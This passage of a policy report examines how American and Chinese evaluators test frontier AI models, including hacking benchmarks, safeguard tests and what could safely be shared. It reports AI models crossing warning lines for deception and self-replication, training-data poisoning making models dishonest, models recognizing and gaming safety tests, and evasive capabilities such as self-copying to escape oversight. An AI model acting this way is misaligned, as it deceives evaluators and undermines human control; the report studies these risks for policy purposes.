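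Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give another reason for caution. In their model of a race between two countries, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. If the same is true of AI, help that speeds up the laggard could bring the danger sooner, even if it also makes the laggard's models somewhat safer.

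Bucknall and colleagues still think cooperation on evaluations is unlikely to advance the most capable models directly, because a test measures a model without improving it. They consider evaluations riskier to cooperate on than written protocols and best practices, which mostly set out what both sides already know. By that reasoning, the risk of sharing depends heavily on the method. Sharing advice on how to check whether a model cheated on a test is much less risky than sharing a new technique for making it a better hacker. The objection is a good reason to withhold some methods, but not all of them.

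### Methods that nobody uses

A company may know how to run a test and still not run it. In its review of earlier research, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes Chinese laboratories as aware of tests for dangerous capabilities but not yet using them systematically. Their practice has been changing. The problem also exists outside China. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

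Competition weakens those incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their position in the race and what had happened in earlier rounds. Once the analysis controlled for these, people's general attitude to risk did not significantly predict who chose the unsafe option. Some kept choosing it even when it put them at substantial risk. The findings are exploratory, and governments and companies may behave differently from people in a game. But the results suggest that a laboratory that is behind might skip a test it knows how to run.

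Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of three competing companies. Each company bears only part of the danger it creates and gains by arriving first. Gan applies the model to an accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, it does not slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord.

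Safety work can reduce danger without slowing anyone down. In Gan's main scenario, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, would lower that chance to about 54%. A common rule on how much computing power goes to making models stronger would lower it to about 4%. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to make predictions, but they show how safety measures could be well worth having and still reduce the risk much less than a limit on the pace of development.

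This objection has a large effect in the worked example. If only half of the dangerous models in the receiving country go through the improved tests, the benefit falls from 4 to 2. With c at 2, a country that shares without getting anything back now gains nothing, even when s is 1, and an exchange gains each side only 0.5 when s is 0.25. An exchange between governments has an advantage here because governments can require companies to test. Chinese rules already require companies to run some safety evaluations, so a method that Chinese officials adopted could spread quickly.

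### False assurance

Sharing could also make things worse if the two governments agreed on a weak test and then trusted it. Officials might settle for a test that both sides found easy to accept, and a company could point to a passing score as proof that its model was safe. If this led testers to drop stricter checks, their miss rate could rise from 10% to 12%, and the sharer would lose 2s as well as c.

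Bucknall and colleagues warn that international work on protocols can become too politicized and lose scientific rigor. They also note that governments and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests, although the most influential bodies still work well.

A good common test also has a drawback. If both countries replace their own methods with it, they will tend to miss the same dangerous models. In the earlier calculation, two unrelated sets of tests let through only 1% of dangerous models, but two identical sets would let through 10%, even though each country's testers were just as good. A dangerous model that had learned to recognize the common test could pass in both countries.

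This argument is stronger against a single shared standard than against an exchange of practices. Two countries can explain their methods to each other and keep using different ones. They can also treat a shared test as a minimum that each adds to, rather than as a certificate of safety. The World Internet Conference recommends that evaluators state the scope and limits of each test, which would make it harder to mistake a passing score for proof of safety.

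## How do American and Chinese evaluators test for extreme risks today?

Both countries run tests they could share. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, publishes tests of Chinese and American models for hacking, deception and other dangers. CAISI publishes tests of Chinese models, mostly for hacking, and has agreements to test American models before release. The two measure hacking in fairly similar ways, but they have much less in common on biological weapons, loss of control, and what happens after a bad result.

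### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and results

The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group. The framework's red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards. Evaluators place each model in a green, yellow or red zone, depending partly on who will have access to it. For example, a model that can write malware is riskier if anyone can download it than if only ten vetted companies can use it.

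The current version, 2.0, dates from July 2026. It has red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in a companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the first test results a year earlier. The tests covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, AI research without human control, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it.

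Those verdicts predate an update that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published under the same title in February 2026, covering eight Chinese and five American models. They updated five of the seven areas, but not biological and chemical risks or collusion, and their summary no longer sorts models into zones. They found that corrupting just 1–5% of a model's training data could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. They also added a self-replication test in which the model faces a constant threat of shutdown.

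Their hacking test, PACEbench, works much like the practice networks in the hospital example. It has 32 tasks, which use real, publicly known software flaws:

- 17 tasks with a single vulnerable computer
- 7 tasks with several computers, some of which may have no flaw to exploit
- 5 tasks in which the model must break into one computer to reach the next
- 3 tasks in which an up-to-date firewall protects the target

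The model gets professional hacking tools, instructions to keep trying, and up to five attempts, and one success counts as a solution. Its overall score is 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D, where A, B, C and D are its scores from 0 to 1 on the four groups, in the order above. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 10 of the 17 single-computer tasks, so its A is 0.59.

| Model | Developer | Single-computer tasks | Overall score |
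|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 0.59 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 0.41 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba (China) | 0.35 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | ByteDance (China) | 0.35 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (China) | 0.41 | 0.166 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Google (US) | 0.47 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax (China) | 0.35 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance (China) | 0.29 | 0.075 |
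| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Moonshot (China) | 0.24 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | xAI (US) | 0.06 | 0.012 |

According to the update's text, no model got past a firewall, but its results table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each completing one of the three firewall tasks. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, but they still rank first and second. With only 32 tasks, the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

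Liu and colleagues also concluded that no model could complete an attack through a chain of linked computers. That was a reasonable finding about the models available in January 2026, but newer ones have since completed long simulated attacks in British and American tests.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the 2025 findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI also uses Inspect.

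The resemblance makes an exchange easier, because the two sides could compare results without first explaining their tools. It also somewhat weakens one argument for the exchange. If Chinese testers have adopted Western methods, they are more likely to miss the same dangers as Western testers.

### Other Chinese evaluators

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform is the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks, and its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Regular tracking can reveal whether safeguards are keeping up with abilities, which a single test of one model can't.

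More than one Chinese laboratory works on these risks. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions have published their own frontier risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026).

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank in the industry ministry, is closer to the government. It has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024, and ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI, judged it the most regularly updated of three Chinese benchmarks. But the 2026 edition includes tests of AI smartphones, coding models and development platforms, and much of this testing covers ordinary product security that has little to do with mass harm.

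### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers have published much less about extreme risks than American ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

A company might run tests and keep the results private. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a forum post, mentions an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release. The post estimates a less than one in five chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind. Neither the claim nor the estimate is strong evidence.

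Z.ai has become more open about its procedures. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported coding scores but no results for hacking or safeguards. It released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, citing dual-use risks, since the same abilities can help defenders and attackers. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.ai's own account, as Tse and colleagues summarize it.

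In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework for open-weight models, in which the zone determines the release:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or staggers the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most dangerous version of their model that someone else could make. A model that refuses to help with an attack may help after a little extra training, so they want developers to do that training themselves and test the result. They also want the strictest testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standardized tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. To apply this rule, a Chinese developer would need a good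 measure of how far its model is behind the American frontier, which CAISI publishes.

The framework is voluntary and sets out procedures, not test scores. It leaves out loss of control because its contributors saw no substantial evidence that publishing model weights makes that danger worse.

### Chinese state rules

The safety evaluations that Chinese rules already require deal largely with what a model says.

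The government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers extreme risks more fully. The Cyberspace Administration, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided its development. The framework recommends establishing "an AI safety assessment system". But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. A third version followed in September 2026, according to the bibliography of Tse and colleagues. So China's binding rules seem to focus on content, while its policy on extreme risks is mostly guidance.

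### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has assessed at least five Chinese releases since September 2025: an early set of DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The early assessments were partly about competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and listed censorship among the risks. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published scores for hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, along with a "CCP alignment score" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The last score concerns political slant, which may matter to users but is not an extreme risk.

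The later assessments estimate how far Chinese models are behind American ones. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the benchmarks used non-public tasks, so the model is unlikely to have seen their answers in training.

CAISI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or about 91%. CAISI can then look up when American models reached a given score.

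CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detail. It finds that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026.

CAISI reports two current hacking benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets toward using each flaw to take control. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity training site. These are the scores, in percent:

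| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No score | 32 (estimate) |

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

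The biology result is less alarming than it sounds, because CAISI graded how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions for growing a virus would look dangerous on this test but might be little help to a terrorist. The result may also understate the risk, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

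CAISI tested the next major Chinese model, Kimi K3, together with UK AISI. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, when Moonshot could still have held the weights back.

Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models, which the assessment didn't name, averaged 76.2%. The most serious outcome was running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the top American models achieved it in 20 on average.

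The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but not that it could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

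UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a few tests and because Kimi K3's overall hacking rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

### Can China trust CAISI's results?

A Chinese official might doubt CAISI's results because its mandate includes helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In its ability tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used versions of the American models without the system-level safeguards that ordinary users face. This reduced refusals and can raise scores, so the comparison could also look unfair. But testing without safeguards is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where no outside filters would hold it back.

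There are good reasons to take the results seriously. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It reported strengths as well as weaknesses. For example, none of the public attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 (get it to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or document). Liu and colleagues, at a Chinese state-backed laboratory, also found that the two models best at hacking were American.

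The best evidence of how a Chinese developer has responded to foreign testing comes from Z.ai. It released GLM-5.3 in stages a month after CAISI's assessment, though nothing shows that the assessment was the reason. Z.ai, at least, is willing to use Western evaluation research, since the framework it wrote with Concordia AI cites a NIST report on monitoring AI systems and a study in which UK AISI tested Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 for hacking.

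American politicians may want CAISI to look for things other than extreme risks, such as hidden Chinese influence. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If CAISI puts more effort into looking for such influence, its results will be less useful for discussing shared dangers with China.

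### Testing American models before release

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. It publishes less about these tests than about its tests of Chinese models, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough they are. The GLM-5.2 assessment does show that CAISI can get versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models that lack system-level safeguards.

AI companies run most of the pre-release tests. Their frameworks list the dangers they test for and the steps they will take if a model becomes too capable. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control.

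Many of the thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they define the risk they will accept, and every company got less than 25%. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and their plans for loss of control mostly described future research.

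Companies also choose who tests their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. CAISI's agreements are a partial exception, but a company can decline to sign one.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, some developers report that their tests can no longer rule out "high" risk from hacking, and several report the same for biological weapons. They have released models anyway, with safeguards. The American system therefore depends heavily on the safeguards working, and Chinese open-weight developers can't rely on them in the same way.

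The US government is still developing its methods. On November 24, 2026, two weeks after Bessent's speech, NIST asked the public to comment on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model, measured, for example, by how much better novices do at a laboratory task with the model than with only a search engine. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Both the draft guide and DualChem are public, so American officials could bring them to a meeting with China without revealing secrets.

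### How the two sides compare

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Shanghai AI Laboratory uses 32 practice tasks and public hacking challenges | CAISI uses ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and, with UK AISI, a simulated company network |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory's 2025 tests covered hazardous knowledge, refusals and fixing errors in lab procedures; its 2026 update didn't repeat them | CAISI's published tests of GLM-5.2 cover willingness to answer, not accuracy; companies run their own tests |
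| Loss of control | The laboratory tests deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research | Some companies cover it in their frameworks; CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't |
| Threshold | Yellow and red lines | Companies set their own; CAISI compares models without giving a pass mark |
| Publication | The laboratory publishes scores for models from both countries; developers publish little | CAISI publishes its tests of Chinese models; companies publish frameworks |
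| Consequence for release | Restriction or suspension under a voluntary framework; binding rules focus on content | Mostly the developer's decision, though the government has ordered Anthropic to limit access to some models |

The two sides agree most on how to test for hacking. Both give a model tools, let it work alone on realistic targets, and check whether it breaks in. Both have used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. But they describe the results differently. CAISI would say a Chinese model with a low hacking score "lags", while Liu and colleagues would say it poses less risk. An American official could therefore present a high score as an achievement while a Chinese official presents the same score as a danger.

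They also use the word "uplift" differently. Liu and colleagues estimate uplift by having a model attempt hacking challenges by itself. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a person. A model that fails a challenge alone might still give a human hacker the hint she needs. Studies with human volunteers can detect this, but they cost more and take longer.

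In biology, neither side has recently published much that the other could check. CAISI's mandate covers biological weapons, so it has probably done more work than it has published, perhaps withholding some for security reasons. Even so, each side has little evidence of how well the other tests for one of the dangers most likely to cross borders.

China has published work on loss of control that CAISI hasn't matched. Shanghai AI Laboratory has released results for deception and self-replication in models from both countries, while CAISI's assessments concentrate on misuse and security. The United States has more to offer in other areas. CAISI, a government body, has agreements that let it test unreleased models for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and no Chinese counterpart is publicly known. Chinese developers have also published few test results of their own.

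Evaluators in both countries increasingly face models that recognize tests. The laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This is a promising subject for an exchange, since both countries now have the problem and neither has a reason to want the other's models to behave well only in tests.

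### Have both sides tested the same model?

American and Chinese evaluators have both tested GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues gave it 0.280 on PACEbench, and CAISI used it as a reference point for GLM-5.2's overall ability. These results can't be used to check each other, because PACEbench measures hacking and CAISI's scale combines several subjects.

Other apparent matches are between different models with similar names. For example, Liu and colleagues tested Kimi-K2-Instruct and GLM-4.7, while CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2. A direct comparison would be fairly easy for open-weight models, since testers in both countries can download the same file.

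China does not appear to have taken part in any multinational joint testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States and other governments launched in 2024, has run joint tests, but China was not a founding member. In the Kimi K3 assessment, two Western governments jointly tested a Chinese model.

Chinese experts help set research priorities. The steering committee listed in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, alongside Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Agreeing on what to study is easier than testing a model together, because it doesn't require anyone to reveal a method or accept an unwelcome score.

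## What could be shared without giving away secrets or capabilities?

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks of working with a rival on the technical side of AI safety:

- The work could advance AI capabilities in general, including harmful ones.
- It could help the rival in particular, and so reduce the leader's advantage.
- It could expose sensitive information about other things. To estimate how much damage AI hacking could do at home, for example, researchers need detailed knowledge of their own country's networks.
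- It could create openings for harm. A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides build together.

They apply these risks to four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared tools, such as testing software or a cluster of computers. Evaluations are the tests themselves. This is roughly how the areas compare:

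| Area | Advances AI in general? | Helps the rival? | Exposes secrets? | Creates openings for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely | Little, if it covers only facts both sides know | Yes, for example if inspectors enter a data center | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | No, because they record existing knowledge | Very little | Only if they are very detailed | Not directly, but a country could push for rules that favor it |
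| Infrastructure | Possibly, because general tools have many uses | Possibly, though sharing makes the rival's progress easier to notice | Sometimes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through misuse or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Not directly | Yes, if testers share elicitation techniques | Yes for hacking and weapons, but not for many other subjects | Little for shared question sets, more for joint testing |

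Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification is a good candidate for sharing because it checks a claim that somebody has already made. For example, checking a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset should reveal only whether the statement is true, whereas investigating what data the developer used could uncover anything.

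This good rating applies more to researching verification than to carrying it out, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data center may also see how the owner protects the building. Verification is also less urgent for the United States and China than protocols, since they haven't agreed to any limits on AI that they would need to verify.

Protocols are well suited to sharing because they mostly write down what both sides already know. American developers have published safety frameworks, and several leading Chinese developers have signed safety commitments released by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, so both countries have something to start from. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest common standards for protecting model weights from theft, with each company keeping its own security measures secret. That would fit Bessent's aim of keeping strong models away from criminals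 and terrorists.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND, similarly recommends focusing on subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting, and probably avoiding technical cooperation. By that standard, research on verification would be riskier than Bucknall and colleagues think. The two sources aren't fully independent, since two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND.

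Bucknall and colleagues deliberately compare only risks, not benefits, so their ranking can't show that a safe topic is worth discussing. They also write that rivals needn't avoid evaluations altogether. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", which covers both protocols and evaluations. A rule that testers must record how many attempts they allowed is a protocol, while the prompt that got a model to write working malware is an evaluation method. The two governments could exchange many protocols without sharing any evaluation methods.

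### Tests for weapons

Tests of whether an AI model can help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are the hardest to share. An expert writing a good question about making a dangerous virus has to know which steps most people fail at. A list of such questions would show a reader what amateurs are missing, even without the answers.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals focus on tests that don't require secrets, such as those for false or biased content. This would be safe, but it would miss most of the extreme risks that give the two countries a reason to cooperate.

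It would also leave out the topics experts most want officials to discuss. When Kimmel combined his experts' ratings of value and feasibility, the top topics were nuclear risk, non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. Testers can share the least about several of these.

Officials can avoid revealing test questions by discussing controls instead of tests. For example, they can compare who gets access to a model that is very good at biology, and what a developer does when a user asks the model about a dangerous virus.

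Another option is to concentrate on loss of control. Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish offensive capabilities from evasive ones in *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to unofficial dialogues published twelve days before the Geneva meeting. Knowing how to build a biological weapon is an offensive capability, while an evasive capability would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't control.

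Testers often have to strengthen a dangerous ability to measure it, so explaining a test for an offensive capability can teach a rival how to get a weapon. It is harder to see how China could use a model it couldn't control to attack the United States. Guest and Williams therefore consider it less risky to share technical details of tests for evasive capabilities. For example, testers could explain how to simulate a harmful action, such as sending fraudulent emails, so that the model doesn't actually carry it out.

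Guest and Williams concede that methods for testing whether a model can act alone might help someone build better AI agents. That risk matters less now than in 2024, because developers in both countries routinely build agents. The United States could also learn from an exchange, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more on deception and self-replication than CAISI has. Loss of control may therefore be the best extreme risk to start with in technical exchanges.

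The two sides could also work on problems that affect every test. If a model was trained on the test questions, for instance, its score will be too high whether the subject is chemistry or hacking. Bucknall and colleagues think such basic research on evaluation is less likely to expose secrets about current systems.

### A ladder from definitions to models

"Best practices" could mean anything from a list of definitions to access to an unreleased model. The table below ranks eight possibilities from least to most sensitive. The last column is partly guesswork, because neither government has explained who would approve what.

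| What they share | Benefit | What could leak | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both sides know what the other means by terms such as "incident" | Almost nothing | The delegations, with advice from standards bodies |
| Risk categories | Each sees which dangers the other tests for | Which dangers worry a government most | The delegations and the agencies responsible for each danger |
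| Reporting formats | Each can interpret the other's results | Nothing from a blank form, but possibly methods from a completed one | CAISI, its Chinese counterparts, and the developers who would use the forms |
| Test procedures | Each can adopt better methods | Ways to bring out dangerous abilities | Testing bodies, developers and security agencies |
| Thresholds | Both know which results should delay a release | How much risk a government accepts | Senior officials and the developers who would have to comply |
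| Aggregate results | Each gets a warning of dangerous new abilities | How capable unreleased models are | The developer and security agencies |
| Test questions | Each can repeat the other's tests exactly | Weapons knowledge, and questions that developers could train on | The authors of the test and, for weapons, the agencies that control classified information |
| Model access | Each can check the other's claims | The model's abilities and weaknesses, and possibly the model itself | The developer and its government |

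The order of the middle rungs depends on the details. A company's published threshold is not secret, but a precise procedure for bringing out a model's hacking ability might be. Bucknall and colleagues treat thresholds as fairly safe to discuss, as does RAND. Thresholds become more sensitive when a government adds numbers, because a rival could then work out how much danger that government will tolerate.

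The incident channel needs a shared vocabulary. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI incident, along with rules for how serious an incident must be before someone reports it, what information to share, and with whom. The American side could learn from China about incident reporting. RAND pointed out in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while Americans were still discussing how to do it.

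Agreeing on risk categories would help because the two countries classify the dangers differently. Siddiqui and colleagues made a start by comparing 44 public documents, and officials could update that comparison without revealing anything new. Officials could, for example, list chemical weapons separately from gambling and pornography.

Guest and Williams explain that even discussing categories of danger can reveal something. If the American delegation suddenly raises AI-designed viruses, the Chinese may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American model has become good at designing them. News that a company has started red-teaming for a particular danger could have the same effect. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing on a fixed list of dangers and going through all of it at every meeting.

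Aggregate results are more revealing. A score for an unreleased model gives warning of a new danger, but a rival can also use it to decide where to invest and how much risk to take. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of AI races that differ on whether such disclosure makes a race more dangerous. It does in the older model, but in the newer one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments could reveal less by reporting only whether an AI model is above or below an agreed threshold.

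Sharing test questions can ruin a test even if nobody misuses the knowledge in them, because a developer may train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. If such environments became reliable, one country could run its questions on the other's model without revealing them. But each side would have to trust the software, and a partner might hide a backdoor in a joint system.

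Sharing access to unreleased models is unrealistic for now. The US government still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users, so it is very unlikely to let Chinese officials test the model's successor.

Testers in both countries could compare reports on the same open-weight model without revealing anything about an unreleased one. The comparison could still reveal how skilled the testers are. If the Americans reported a score of 60% and the Chinese reported 30%, the Chinese would learn that a much better method of eliciting the model's capabilities exists, although not how it works.

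### Why reporting formats matter

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An American tester gives it one attempt per network and reports a 10% success rate. A Chinese tester gives it ten attempts per network, counts a network as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 65%, because 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

If both testers use a threshold of 25%, the American will clear the model for release and the Chinese tester will hold it back. Both are honest, but an official who sees only the two scores might suspect the Americans of hiding a danger or the Chinese of exaggerating one.

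A form with fields for the number of attempts and the scoring rule would clear up much of the confusion. The American could then convert the Chinese score into a rate per attempt: 1 − (1 − 0.65)^(1/10) ≈ 0.10.

That conversion works only if the networks are equally difficult. If a model always breaks into one network in ten and never into the other nine, it will score 10% whether it gets one attempt or ten at each. A model that scores 10% with one attempt could therefore score anywhere from 10% to 65% with ten, depending on how its successes are spread across the networks. So the form should also include the results on each network.

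Which score matters more depends on the threat. The 10% is more relevant if a bank's security team will catch an intruder after one failed attempt, and the 65% is more relevant if a criminal can practice on a copy of the bank's software at home. If testers report both, readers don't have to guess the one they need.

This confusion could easily arise with real tests. The model in the example would score about 41% on average under the five-attempt rule of PACEbench, the Shanghai AI Laboratory test.

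*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It notes that companies and government institutes regularly publish results of such tests but are inconsistent about the details they include. The standard lists the information outsiders need to interpret a result, and readers can use it to score a company's report.

A standard like this is a good candidate for an early exchange. Officials can discuss what a report on a biological test should contain without discussing biology, and testers can describe their scoring while keeping the questions secret. The standard wouldn't achieve much by itself, because Chinese developers publish few results on extreme risks in any format. It would be more useful if they also agreed to publish more.

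### Singer's limits and the role of companies

Singer would let the two sides discuss how best to structure red teams, but thinks neither should explain how it tries to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in dual-use fields such as biology.

The need to protect both secrets and capabilities limits what can be shared about test procedures. American testers could describe how many people they put on a red team, what mix of skills it needs, how long it works, and whether it can delay a release. They couldn't share the prompts that worked. A prompt that extracts private data from a model during a test may also extract it from the model that customers use, so sharing the prompt could enable an attack.

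Singer's limits are sensible but incomplete because they don't clearly cover hacking tests, which RAND warns could also be used as training material. A detailed method for getting a model to complete a difficult attack should therefore not be shared either, even if it involves no biology or private data.

RAND argues that withholding such methods could be worthwhile because a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that withholding them achieves little, since skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of them anyway. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggests that the American lead in hacking is about four months. If so, a method that saved a Chinese laboratory two months would halve it.

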